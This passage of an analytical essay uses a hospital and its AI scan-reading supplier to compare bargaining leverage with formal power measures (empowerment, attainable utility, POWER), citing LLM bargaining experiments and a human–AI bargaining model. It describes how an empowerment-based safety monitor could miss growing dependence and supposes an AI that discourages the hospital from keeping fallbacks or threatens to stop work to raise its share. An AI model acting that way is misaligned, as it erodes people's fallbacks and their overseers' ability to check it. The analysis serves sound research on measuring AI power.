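The equal split and the outside-option principle differ most when fallbacks are poor. When the regional centre closes, the equal split predicts that the AI's share rises from 30 to 40, while the outside-option principle predicts no change. Binmore and colleagues compared the two approaches in an experiment, and the outside-option prediction performed well against the convention of using outside options as disagreement payoffs.

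A later experiment in a different setting also favours the outside-option principle. In *Honesty and Informal Agreements*, Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič (2015) studied informal deals between people they assumed to be honest but to find it hard to resist temptation. They adapted two classical solutions to this setting, "split-the-difference" (the equal split of the gain) and "deal-me-out" (the outside-option principle). A version of deal-me-out that allowed for temptation clearly performed best. Because they had modified the solution, their result supports the plain rule less strongly than that of Binmore and colleagues.

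People may not bargain as precisely as the formulas suggest. In *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) found that participants responded less to their bargaining position than theory predicts. Participants earned their disagreement payoffs, whereas most earlier experimenters had assigned them. Some bargaining was free negotiation, and some was a Nash demand game, in which both sides name a claim at the same time and get what they claim only if the claims add up to no more than the total. About a quarter of the time, one person's disagreement payoff was more than half the total, so an equal division would have left that person worse off than no deal. The hospital is in this position at stages 0 and 1.

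If hospital managers and suppliers behave in the same way, actual contract terms will move less than the table suggests. Under the equal split, the hospital should lose 10 points when its fallback gets worse by 20. With a muted response, it might lose 4 or 5. The hospital's exposure would still be as large as the ceiling implies, but anyone who inferred it from the contract would underestimate it.

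### Language models as bargainers

Either side might hand its negotiations to a language model, and one recent experiment suggests that such models can press an advantage much harder than people do. In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol play buyer and seller. The seller could spend \$8,000 to adapt a unit for one buyer. This raised the unit's value to that buyer from \$10,000 to \$22,000, but nobody else had any use for it. In the version without a contract, the buyer then named a price, and the seller could only accept or reject it.

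The seller in this game resembles the hospital at its weakest, since it has no alternative and no chance to make an offer. In a separate test, buyers who learned that the seller had already adapted the unit offered at most \$1,000 for it, even in scenarios that tripled the other amounts and made the unit worth \$66,000. Such an offer demands almost exactly the most the seller would concede. The sellers in the main games acted as though they expected such low offers. They adapted the unit in none of the 864 games in which the buyer could name its own price, but in all 288 games in which the buyer could only pay a fixed \$15,000 or go without.

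Human sellers adapted more often than the language models did in the same situation. Yao and colleagues took their design from a laboratory experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz, in which both sides took part and the seller adapted in 41.5% of pairs without a contract, although theory predicts that no seller will. The human rate rose to 67.2% when the buyer had an option to buy at a fixed price but could let it lapse and offer less. Hoppe and Schmitz think the rate rose because the contract served as a reference point for what each side felt entitled to. The language models' rate was zero in both cases, even when the prompt included \$15,000 as a commonly quoted price. A hospital that counts on its old fee to restrain a supplier may therefore be relying on a habit of human negotiators that these models didn't show.

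The models were told to maximise profit, but their investment decisions didn't change when Yao and colleagues removed that instruction in a further experiment. A more serious limitation is that the seller's alternative was worth zero in every game. The experiment therefore can't show how a buyer's offer would change if that alternative got better or worse, which is the comparison that matters for the hospital.

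Longer negotiations seem to go differently. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), language models bargained over several attributes of a deal across many turns. Given information about what the other side wanted, the models represented it accurately and early in their reasoning, but this did not reliably get them better terms. The final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared humans, language models and statistical agents under identical conditions. The language models negotiated conservatively and accepted most offers. This study predates the models that Yao and colleagues used, so its results may be a poor guide to current ones.

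The task probably explains the difference between these results. A model that has to name one price under fully stated rules can work out the lowest acceptable offer, whereas a long negotiation over many attributes gives it more chances to waste an advantage. A supplier's model might then fail to use much of its leverage, and a hospital's model that accepts most offers might concede more than its fallback requires.

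### Mohseni's model

The hospital's losses have a counterpart in Mohseni's model, where humanity and AI divide one unit of resources. If humans get a share $h$, their payoff is $1 - e^{-sh}$, where $s$ is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything and $s$ was 1, so their payoff was $1 - e^{-1}$, or about 0.63. If bargaining with the AI fails, they lose a fraction $\delta$ of this:

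$$d_H = (1 - \delta)(1 - e^{-1})$$

The human disagreement payoff $d_H$ falls from 0.57 when $\delta$ is 0.1 to 0.13 when $\delta$ is 0.8. The pre-AI payoff is 0.63 in both cases. For the hospital, whose pre-AI payoff was 60 points, $\delta$ would be 0 at stage 1, a third at stage 2 and two thirds at stage 3. At stage 0 it would be negative, because the rival reads more scans than the staff ever did.

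Two other parameters describe the AI. Its capability is how much output it gets from each unit of resources. Its independence is the fraction of its productivity it would keep if humans no longer received enough to sustain their labour and institutions. Neither appears in the formula for $d_H$, so $\delta$ can rise while both stay fixed. Mohseni proves that when $\delta$ rises, humans' share in the agreement falls or stays the same.

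A worked example, not one of Mohseni's own, gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose the AI doesn't care about human welfare, its independence is 0.2, and the two sides have equal bargaining weights. As in his illustrations, let $s$ be 3 and let humans need a share of at least 0.05 to sustain what they supply. By his formulas, raising $\delta$ from 0.1 to 0.8 cuts the human share from about 0.50 to about 0.34 and raises the AI's from about 0.50 to about 0.66. The human payoff falls from 0.77 to just over 0.63, so humans lose nearly all the benefit of having AI.

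In this calculation, the AI's capability doesn't affect how the two sides divide the resources, because it multiplies what the AI would get from an agreement and what it would get alone by the same number. This result is the closest a published model comes to the hospital's case, in which one party's position gets worse and the other's share grows even though what the other can do stays the same.

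Mohseni instead illustrates his results with a path along which four quantities rise together: capability grows a thousandfold, independence goes from 0.1 to 1, $\delta$ from 0.2 to 0.95, and the AI's bargaining weight from 0.15 to 1. A little over a quarter of the way along, trade with an uncaring AI stops leaving humans better off than they were before AI. He attributes this change to the AI's growing bargaining weight, though the other three quantities have also risen by then.

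His wider tests also suggest that some other parameters have more influence than $\delta$. He drew 16,384 combinations of parameters and calculated how much the AI would have to care about humans for both sides to be better off together than apart. When the value of the AI's goal grows with its capability, this requirement has a rank correlation of 0.15 with $\delta$, 0.40 with independence and 0.32 with bargaining weight. He cautions that these figures describe the ranges he chose and are not estimates of cause. The hospital example shows that the loss of fallbacks can be enough to make humans lose out to AI, but these figures are a reason not to treat it as the main route in general.

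### What the AI's side loses by withdrawing

So far the AI's side has lost only its share of the 100 points by walking away. But a supplier that withdraws from a hospital may lose its reputation and other contracts along with the fee, so the hospital has leverage too.

Suppose that being this hospital's supplier brings in other business worth $c$ points a week, which would disappear if the AI stopped reading. The AI side's gain from a deal is now $x + c$, and Nash's solution becomes

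$$x = \frac{(100 - d) - c}{2}$$

The first term in the numerator is the most the hospital would concede to keep the AI. The second is the most the supplier would concede to keep the hospital, since the supplier would rather read the scans for free and concede up to $c$ more points than lose the account. The AI's share is half the difference between the two sides' leverage.

With $c$ at 20, the AI's side gets −5, 10, 20 and 30 points at the four stages. The negative figure means that at stage 0 the supplier would give the hospital something extra, perhaps free training or equipment, to keep it as a customer. The objection is right that mutual dependence can cancel or reverse the AI's advantage, but the AI's share still rises by 35 points from stage 0 to stage 3, exactly as it did when $c$ was zero. The share would stay at its original 5 points only if the supplier's stake grew from 0 to 70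 as the hospital lost its fallbacks, and nothing in the example would make that happen.

Under the outside-option principle, the same stake of 20 makes no difference at stages 0 and 1, when the hospital's fallback already determines the deal. At stages 2 and 3, it lowers the AI's share from 50 to 40.

In Mohseni's version of this point, humans have two sources of leverage: the AI's dependence on what they supply and the loss they can impose on it if bargaining fails. Suppose humans need a third of all resources to be as well off as before AI, as they do when $s$ is 3. An uncaring AI with an independence of 0.8 gains only a fifth of its output from human cooperation, so it would never agree to give them a third. If humans could also impose a loss equal to another fifth of its potential output, it would accept a human share of up to two fifths, so a deal that protects them becomes possible.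 But Mohseni measures this loss relative to what the AI can produce, so it has to grow with the AI's capability to keep giving humans leverage.

A stake also affects whether a threat to withdraw is credible. Suppose the supplier signed a contract for 5 points a week at stage 0, but after the rival closes it demands 20 and threatens to stop reading for good if the hospital refuses. If the hospital refuses, the supplier can keep reading and get 5, or stop and get nothing. If it also has a stake of 20 in the relationship, it would lose 25 points a week by stopping. A hospital that knows this can reasonably doubt the threat and refuse, even though it would lose more than the supplier if the supplier stopped.

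A threat to stop for a short time is harder to dismiss. In one idle week, the supplier would lose 25 points and the hospital would lose 35, because the hospital's scans would go to the staff and its total would fall from 95 to 60. If the hospital then gave in, the supplier would gain an extra 15 points in every later week and recover its loss within two weeks. Whether the hospital would give in depends on how long each side can hold out, which becomes harder for the hospital as it loses more fallbacks. At stage 3, the hospital would lose 75 points in an idle week under the same contract, while the supplier would still lose 25.

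If the contract is about to expire, the supplier may not need to threaten anything. The AI will stop reading when the contract ends unless both sides sign a new one, so the hospital has to compare the new terms with its fallback, whether or not the supplier would have been willing to withdraw.

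## Why the AI's empowerment does not change

As the hospital loses its fallbacks, the AI's leverage rises from 10 points to 80. Its empowerment, one of the three formal measures of its own power, can stay at exactly 1 bit, but it can also rise or fall depending on what we assume the AI can sense.

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later senses. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) treat the environment as a communication channel from the agent's actuators (the parts it acts with) to its sensors. They define empowerment as the capacity of this channel, which is the most information it can reliably carry.

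In symbols, let $A$ be the AI's action and $S'$ the state it senses afterwards. Then

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S'), \qquad I(A; S') = H(S') - H(S' \mid A)$$

$H(S')$ is the entropy of the later state, or the uncertainty about it before the action is known. $H(S' \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The difference, $I(A; S')$, is the mutual information between the action and the later state. The maximum is over $p(a)$, the probabilities with which the agent might choose its actions.

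Suppose the AI tosses a fair coin to decide whether to read or stay idle, and its later state shows which it did. Before the toss, the two possible later states are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Knowing the action removes all of it, so the mutual information between action and later state is 1 bit. If the AI read 90% of the time, its later state would be easier to guess and the mutual information would be about 0.47 bits. The even mix gives the maximum, so the AI's empowerment is 1 bit.

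The coin is used only for the calculation. A scan reader that has worked every week for years has the same 1 bit of empowerment as one that alternates between working and not working, because empowerment measures what the agent could do. Klyubin and colleagues compare this to removing the agent's controller and studying the empty shell.

When every action has one definite result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment*. Two states give 1 bit and four give 2. When chance affects the result, the count becomes an "effective" number of states, as Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) put it in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*. Empowerment is zero if the outcome is the same whatever the agent does, and highest if no two actions can lead to the same state.

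### Own activity

Under the own-activity description, the AI can reach two states, working and idle, so its empowerment is 1 bit at all four stages.

One might suspect that this result depends on keeping the AI ignorant of the fallbacks. Suppose, then, that it senses next week's fallbacks $F'$ as well as its own activity $X'$. The chain rule for mutual information splits what the two together reveal about the action:

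$$I(A; X', F') = I(A; X') + I(A; F' \mid X')$$

The last term is how much someone who already knows the AI's activity can learn about the action from the fallbacks. Under the factoring condition, next week's fallbacks have the same probabilities whatever the AI does, so they give no information about the action, and the term is zero for every choice of $p(a)$. Only $I(A; X')$ is left, and its maximum is still 1 bit. An AI that sees its rival shut down learns something about the market, but the closure gives no information about what the AI did.

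Engineers use the same step for ordinary communication channels. *On Linear Operator Channels over Finite Fields* (Yang, Ho and colleagues, 2010) considers a network that scrambles messages at random, where only the receiver can see how they were scrambled. The scrambling is independent of the message, so by itself it carries no information about the message, and the corresponding term in the chain rule is zero.

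Salge and colleagues describe an experiment that separates sensing something from being able to affect it. An agent on a grid with a box in the middle can move in four directions or do nothing. If the box is fixed in place, sensing it doesn't change the agent's five-step empowerment at any position. If the agent can push the box, its empowerment near the box is higher when it senses the box than when it doesn't. The sensor lets the agent tell apart states that looked the same before, though it doesn't let the agent bring about any new ones. The hospital's fallbacks correspond to the fixed box. The AI can't affect them, so sensing them adds nothing to its empowerment.

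### The full description

The full description records whether the scan was read and who read it, so what happens after an idle week now depends on the fallbacks. The previous proof no longer applies because who reads the scan depends on the AI's action, but the AI's empowerment is still 1 bit at every stage.

The reason is easier to see with the mutual information written the other way round, which gives the same number:

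$$I(A; S') = H(A) - H(A \mid S')$$

The AI worked if the state records it as the reader, and was idle if the state records the rival, the staff, the regional centre or nobody. Since the state always identifies the action, $H(A \mid S')$ is zero and the mutual information equals $H(A)$. With two actions, $H(A)$ is at most 1 bit.

The channel already carries as much information as two actions can put into it. A worse fallback changes the odds among the states that follow idleness, but none of those states can follow work, so the resulting state still shows which action the AI took. Salge and colleagues warn about this effect, which they call the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". If an agent could sense every action it had ever taken, its empowerment would be the same in every situation and therefore useless for comparing them. For example, a scan reader that sensed a complete record of who read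 the scans in each of the past 12 weeks would have 12 bits of empowerment over that period at both stage 0 and stage 3.

Constant empowerment under the full description is therefore weak evidence that nothing important has changed. The AI would still have 1 bit of empowerment even if every scan went unread in the weeks it was idle.

### When only the outcome counts

The answer is different under the outcome description. Suppose there is a single scan, and the AI senses only whether anyone read it correctly and on time. If the AI works, the scan is always read properly. If the AI stays idle, a fallback reads it properly with probability $p$, and the AI can't tell that result from its own work.

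Information theorists call this a Z-channel: one of two signals always arrives intact, and the other sometimes turns into the first. Its capacity follows from the definition in a few steps. Let $q$ be the probability that the AI stays idle, so that the scan is missed with probability $u = q(1-p)$. Write $h(p)$ for the entropy of an event with probability $p$:

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

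The outcome has entropy $h(u)$. Once one knows the action, uncertainty remains only if the AI was idle, and then it is $h(p)$. The mutual information is therefore

$$I = h(u) - q\,h(p) = h(u) - u k, \qquad k = \frac{h(p)}{1-p}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives $\log_2\frac{1-u}{u} = k$, so the best $u$ is $1/(1 + 2^k)$. Putting this back leaves $\log_2(1 + 2^{-k})$, and writing out $2^{-k}$ gives

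$$\mathfrak{E} = \log_2\!\left(1 + (1-p)\,p^{\,p/(1-p)}\right)$$

*Jar Decoding* (2012) gives the same formula in natural logarithms. At stage 1, where $p$ is 0.6, the exponent is 1.5 and $0.6^{1.5}$ is about 0.465. Multiplying by 0.4 gives 0.186, and the base-2 logarithm of 1.186 is about 0.25. The same calculation for the other stages completes the table:

| | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
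|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback value $p$ | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| AI's leverage (points) | 10 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Empowerment, own activity (bits) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Empowerment, full description (bits) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Empowerment, outcome only (bits) | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.62 |

With the rival in business, the AI's choice makes little difference to whether the scan is properly read, so the outcome carries almost no information about that choice. The choice matters more as the fallbacks get worse. *Codes for the Z-channel* (2021) notes that the channel's capacity falls from 1 to 0 as the chance of corruption rises from 0 to 1. So the AI's empowerment would be 1 bit if the hospital had no fallback and zero if the fallback were perfect. Its leverage would be 100 and 0 points in those cases, respectively.

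*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) treats the actions of other agents as interference, which reduces how much each agent can influence its own future state. In the outcome description, the rival's reading interferes in much the same way because it hides whether the AI worked. When the rival closes, this interference weakens and the AI's empowerment rises.

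Outcome empowerment moves in the same direction as leverage but is a poor measure of its size. The loss of staff skills and the closure of the regional centre each add 20 points of leverage, but the first adds 0.16 bits of outcome empowerment and the second adds 0.21. In Emerson's terms, outcome empowerment also depends on the hospital's alternatives but not on its stake, so if every scan became twice as valuable to the hospital, leverage would double at every stage while outcome empowerment stayed the same.

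The rise also depends on sensing one scan at a time. Suppose the AI instead senses how many of the week's 100 scans were properly read. The count is 100 if the AI works and 90, 60, 40 or 20 if it stays idle, depending on the stage. The two counts differ at every stage, so empowerment stays at 1 bit, even though this sensor records only what happened to the patients' scans.

An analyst could also miss the rise by pooling data. If the records contained equal numbers of scans from all four stages without recording the stage, the average $p$ would be 0.525 and the formula would give a single figure of 0.30 bits. Salge and colleagues call this context-free empowerment, and cite a proof that it can't exceed the average of the figures for the separate contexts, which is 0.33 bits here.

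### Whose sensors

The hospital's three descriptions give different results because they assume different sensors. Klyubin and colleagues, who introduced the measure, explicitly count an agent's influence only as the agent itself can perceive it, not as other agents or an all-knowing observer would detect it. Jung and colleagues likewise count only influence that the agent's sensors can register. On this view, whether the outcome description applies depends on the scan reader's inputs. If nobody tells it what became of the scans it didn't read, its empowerment doesn't include the effect of its idleness on patients.

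Shah and colleagues leave more to the modeller. They give each agent a sensor, a matrix that selects which parts of its future state the agent seeks to control, and these need not be all of them. They also find that the selection matters. In earlier work by Charlesworth and Turner, simulated agents that sensed their neighbours through a simple retina, and tried to keep many different views available, formed a cohesive flock with a shared heading. Shah and colleagues' agents, which maximised their own empowerment over continuous states, split into two bands heading in opposite directions. The two studies differ in method as well as in sensors, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of sensing. The box experiment isolates it by changing only the sensor and keeping the world and the agent's actions the same.

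A claim about "the AI's empowerment" is therefore incomplete unless it names the sensed variable. If a system's measured empowerment stays constant while people come to rely on it, the system may have gained no new influence, or the chosen sensor may already have been saturated.

### The same capacity with a different value

Mutual information depends on the probabilities of the outcomes, not on what they are. At stage 3, a working AI always leads to a properly read scan, and an idle one does so 20% of the time. If we swap the two outcomes, a working AI always leads to a missed scan, and an idle one does so 20% of the time. The AI's empowerment is 0.62 bits in both cases. In the original case, the hospital gains 80 points a week when the AI works. After the swap, the hospital loses 80 and would do better to unplug the AI.

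Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove a related result about people's goals in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. They show that changing which goal leads to which outcome can make every goal unattainable without changing the mutual information between goals and outcomes.

Relabelling can also remove leverage. Suppose the properly read scan is replaced with a green light on the AI's casing, which always comes on when the AI works and comes on by chance 20% of the time when it doesn't. An AI that senses the light has 0.62 bits of empowerment. Nobody at the hospital cares about the light, so nobody would give up anything for it. Empowerment has the same value for the light and the diagnosis, so it can't measure what people would give up, even if it happens to rise and fall with leverage in one example.

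### When the AI's own service erodes skill

So far the AI has had no influence over the fallbacks. Suppose instead that ten straight weeks of AI reading leave the staff so out of practice that they lose their skill for good. If the AI is idle for a week before then, they get enough practice to restart the count. The rival has already closed, so the loss takes the hospital from stage 1 to stage 2 and raises the AI's leverage from 40 points to 60.

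Let the AI sense its own activity and whether the staff still have their skill. It doesn't sense the count. Over twelve weeks it can choose any sequence of reading and idling, and before the loss it can end in any of four states:

- Working, skill intact: it takes a week off halfway through and works the rest.
- Idle, skill intact: it does the same but is also idle in the last week.
- Working, skill lost: it works all twelve weeks.
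- Idle, skill lost: it works eleven weeks and stops.

Each sequence has one definite result, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of 4, or 2 bits. After the loss, the AI can end up working or idle, but the skill is gone either way. That leaves two states, so empowerment falls to 1 bit while the AI's leverage rises by half.

The AI's empowerment falls because the loss of the staff's skill is permanent. Before the loss, the AI could either preserve the skill or destroy it, and afterwards it can do neither. If ten idle weeks in a row restored the skill, the AI could reach all four states from either position, and its empowerment would be 2 bits before and after. The drop is real by the measure's definition, since the AI has lost influence over something it senses. But that skill was the hospital's best remaining protection against the AI.

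The result also depends on how far ahead one looks. Klyubin and colleagues note that empowerment reflects only the features of the environment that the agent's actions can reach within the chosen number of steps. If the AI was idle last week, it can't destroy the skill in nine weeks or fewer, so over those periods its empowerment is 1 bit before and after the loss. Over ten weeks it can reach three states, which gives about 1.58 bits, and from eleven weeks on it can reach all four.

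Other sensors give still other results for the same loss:

| What the AI senses at the end | Weeks ahead | Before the loss | After the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own activity | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Own activity and staff skill | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Whether a scan was properly read | 1 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Whether a scan was properly read | 12 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The last row uses a longer horizon of twelve weeks. In that time, the AI could work until the staff lose their skill and then stop, which would leave the hospital with the regional centre's 40%. The figure already includes the harm that the AI could do by first making the hospital dependent, so it doesn't change when the staff lose their skill.

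A safety team that watched for rising empowerment would get a warning from only one of these four versions. The version that senses skill would show the AI's empowerment falling when the hospital most needed a warning. But the same version would have a useful side effect if it were used as an objective. An agent that tries to keep its empowerment high prefers states with more reachable futures, so over a twelve-week horizon it would take at least one week off in every ten, and the staff would keep their skill.

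### Choosing a sensor for people's sake

A designer could define the sensed state as the outcome for people, so that the AI's empowerment rises as the fallbacks disappear. This works for the hospital, provided the designer considers one scan at a time and looks one week ahead.

But the figure would then no longer track the AI's own abilities. If the AI read only 90 scans out of 100, the same as the rival, its outcome empowerment at stage 0 would be zero. It would rise if the AI got better at reading scans or if the rival got worse. A team that wanted to detect new capabilities couldn't tell from the outcome figure alone which had happened.

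The choice also gives up part of empowerment's appeal. Salge and colleagues list task-independence among its virtues, since nobody has to specify a goal. Choosing scans that are read properly over lights on the casing requires a judgement about what matters to the hospital. That judgement is easy here, but it would be much harder for an AI that gave general advice to millions of people.

The most serious problem with a sensor that makes empowerment a better warning of dependence is that it could also make empowerment a worse objective. An AI that tried to raise its outcome empowerment would do better if the hospital's fallbacks were weak. If it could discourage the hospital from training its staff or keeping its contract with the regional centre, it would have a reason to do so. Under the own-activity description it would have no such reason, because its empowerment is 1 bit whatever happens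 to the fallbacks.

Measuring it is also awkward. Klyubin and colleagues explain that one has to know the causal effect of each action, which generally means trying the actions or having a good model of what they would do. If the AI has worked every week for years, its logs contain no idle weeks that would show how well the fallbacks perform. To find $p$, the hospital would have to switch the AI off for a while, or test its staff and the regional centre in some other way. It could then calculate the AI's leverage directly as $100(1-p)$ and would not need to convert the result into bits.

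## Why the AI's attainable utility does not change

Empowerment takes no account of what an agent might want. Attainable utility starts from a goal: it is the best expected total reward an agent could obtain if it pursued that goal as well as possible. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, use the term for what reinforcement learning researchers also call the optimal value:

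$$V^*_R(s) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \cdots\right], \qquad s_0 = s$$

Here $R$ is a reward function that gives each state a number, $s$ is the current state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. An agent has an attainable utility even for goals it doesn't have. For example, a scan reader trained only to read scans still has an attainable utility for the goal of staying idle.

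### One goal at a time

Suppose a goal pays 1 for every week that ends in a particular way and 0 for every other week. As before, consider a single scan, which counts as unread unless someone reads it correctly and on time. The AI's choice this week doesn't limit its choice next week, so its best plan is to find the action with the better chance of reward and repeat it. That chance is the best attainable rate:

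| Goal | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be working | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Be idle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scan read | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scan unread | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The AI can make sure the scan is read by reading it itself, so the fallbacks don't affect that goal. They do affect the goal of leaving the scan unread, because the AI cannot spoil a scan. It can only stay idle, and then a fallback reads the scan properly with probability $p$.

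The last row is the AI's leverage divided by 100. So attainable utility can reproduce leverage exactly, but here only for a goal that the hospital's loss directly serves. An analyst who checked the goals a supplier would normally give a scan reader would find no change. Such a goal needn't be malicious. An AI rewarded for keeping down the cost of follow-up treatment might have a similar one by accident, since a scan that nobody reads leads to no treatment.

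### An average over many goals

Turner and colleagues wanted a measure that doesn't depend on any single goal, so they averaged attainable utility over many reward functions. A plain average has two defects. It credits the agent with the reward of its present state, which it can no longer affect, and it tends to grow without limit as the discount factor approaches 1. Their measure, POWER, corrects both:

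$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of reward functions. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the present state's reward, and the fraction in front turns a discounted total into a weekly rate. With a discount factor of 0.8, the goal "scan unread" at stage 1 is worth 1.6 from next week onwards. Multiplying this by the fraction, which is 0.25, gives the weekly rate of 0.4. The formula holds the hospital's behaviour fixed, but versions of POWER for several agents drop this assumption.

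For the scan reader, POWER is the average, over all reward functions, of the reward from its better action. This average is the same for every discount factor and current state. The calculations below use the distribution from Turner and colleagues' worked example, in which each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

**Own activity.** There are two states, each with its own reward, and the AI can always get the larger reward. The larger of two such draws averages 2/3, so POWER is 2/3 at every stage. This is the highest possible value, because Turner and colleagues prove that POWER never exceeds the expected reward of the best state. They also prove that an agent attains this limit if it can reach any state in one step and stay there, as the scan reader can. An AI that had shut down for good would have a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw.

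**Outcome.** Let $r$ be the reward for a read scan and $u$ the reward for an unread one. Reading pays $r$, and staying idle pays $pr + (1-p)u$, which is more only if $u$ is greater than $r$. The better action therefore pays

$$r + (1-p)\max(u - r,\, 0)$$

The first term averages 1/2. In the second, $u$ is greater than $r$ half the time, and when it is, the difference averages 1/3, so POWER is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{1-p}{6}$.

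**Full description.** There are now three rewards: $x$ if the AI read the scan, $y$ if a fallback read it, and $z$ if nobody did. Reading pays $x$, and staying idle pays $m = py + (1-p)z$. For a given $m$, the larger of $x$ and $m$ averages $(1+m^2)/2$. Since $m$ has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of $(p^2 + (1-p)^2)/12$,

$$\text{POWER} = \frac58 + \frac{p^2 + (1-p)^2}{24}$$

| | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
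|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's leverage (points) | 10 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| POWER, own activity | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| POWER, full description | 0.659 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.653 |
| POWER, outcome only | 0.517 | 0.567 | 0.600 | 0.633 |

Under the full description, POWER dips and then partly recovers while leverage rises throughout. The formula gives the same result for $p$ and $1-p$, so POWER is equal in stages 1 and 2. It would be 2/3 with either a perfect fallback or no fallback, although the AI's leverage would be 0 points with a perfect fallback and 100 with none.

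### What the random rewards leave out

POWER hardly changes under the full description, even though that description records everything about the scan that matters to the hospital. This is because losing a fallback changes two outcomes in opposite directions. If the AI stays idle, it becomes less likely that someone else reads the scan and more likely that nobody does. Over the four stages, the best rate for the goal "a fallback reads it" falls from 0.9 to 0.2, while the rate for "nobody reads it" rises from 0.1 to 0.8. The rate for "the AI reads it" is always 1, so the average of the three is exactly 2/3 at every stage. With uniform rewards, POWER varies only slightly, because an idle week with a near-even mix of results is less likely to yield an unusually high reward.

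For a patient, one of these outcomes is good and the other is dangerous. Each has the same chance of a high reward in the random draw, because the draw doesn't depend on what a state means for humans. Tarsney assumes the same in his theorems, where the distribution of random goals stays the same if outcomes are swapped. This is reasonable for agents whose goals are unknown, since it would be a large assumption that they share the human view of an unread scan. But leverage depends on what the hospital wants, which is known.

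Outcome POWER does rise linearly with leverage, but only because of the half of the reward functions that give a higher reward to an unread scan than to a read one. The best reward for this half averages 0.37 at stage 0 and 0.60 at stage 3, while the average for the other half is 2/3 at every stage.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, objects that POWER depends on an assumed distribution of rewards and mixes control with luck. Under the outcome description, an AI with no choice of action would still average 1/2 by luck, so only 0.017 of the AI's POWER of 0.517 at stage 0 comes from being able to choose. By stage 3, this part has grown to 0.133. Both it and the AI's leverage are then eight times as large as at stage 0, but total POWER has risen by only 23%.

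Oberman begins instead with a ranking that needs no rewards. Like the simplest definition in Tarsney, it compares the futures available from each position. One position ranks at least as high as another if an agent would do at least as well from it under every possible reward function. The stages tie under the own-activity description. Under the outcome description, stage 3 ranks higher because the AI, by varying how often it reads, can set the chance of an unread scan anywhere from 0 to 0.8, compared with 0 to 0.1 at stage 0. Under the full description the two stages are unranked, because an AI that wants a fallback to read the scan would do better at stage 0 and one that wants nobody to read it would do better at stage 3. Numerical measures that respect the ranking can disagree only about unranked pairs like this one, so the dip in the table reflects the choice of rewards as much as anything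 about the AI.

### Whether better goals would repair the measure

A defender of POWER could attribute this result to the uniform draw of reward functions, since nobody expects a real AI system's reward function to favor unread scans half the time. Turner and colleagues point out that POWER is sensitive to the distribution of reward functions. If every function in the distribution rewards only being shut down, a shut-down agent has the highest POWER possible.

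The effect of a more realistic distribution is easy to calculate for the outcome description. Let $q$ be the share of reward functions that rate an unread scan above a read one, and leave the draw otherwise as it was. Then

$$\text{POWER} = \frac{2 - qp}{3}$$

The independent draw has $q = 1/2$. If careful training reduced $q$ to 1%, POWER would rise from 0.664 at stage 0 to 0.666 at stage 3. Realistic goals therefore make POWER less sensitive to the hospital's losses, because the only goals that reflect them are then rare.

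If the designer instead put all the weight on the single goal "scan unread", POWER would be 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, in exact proportion to leverage. But the designer would have built in this result by counting the hospital's loss as the AI's reward, and POWER would no longer measure an ability to achieve a wide range of goals.

Turner and colleagues avoid relying on one distribution by comparing the POWER of two positions under every reassignment of the same rewards to different states. They prove that a position with more options, in a precise sense, has the higher POWER in at least as many reassignments as the other position. If one outcome has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, the outcome description of the hospital gives two cases. Stage 3 has more POWER than stage 0 in one, and they tie in the other. The full description gives three cases, of which one favors stage 3, one favors stage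 0 and one is a tie. Neither stage is favored overall, even though the hospital's cover has fallen from 90 scans to 20.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises a different objection to these votes. An agent maximises its own values, so knowing what it would do if its rewards were rearranged is little help in predicting what it will do. He is arguing against the prediction that AI systems will seek power, but the point also applies to bargaining. The hospital faces one supplier, whose interests it can largely find out.

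Measuring the human's position avoids the problem. Oberman takes one utility function, the human's, and calculates the most that the human can guarantee whatever the AI does. The model concerns an AI that only gives advice, but the same calculation can be applied to the hospital. Because the worst the scan reader can do is stay idle, the result is the hospital's disagreement payoff at each stage, from which the AI's leverage follows. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) still considers many possible goals, but makes them the human's.

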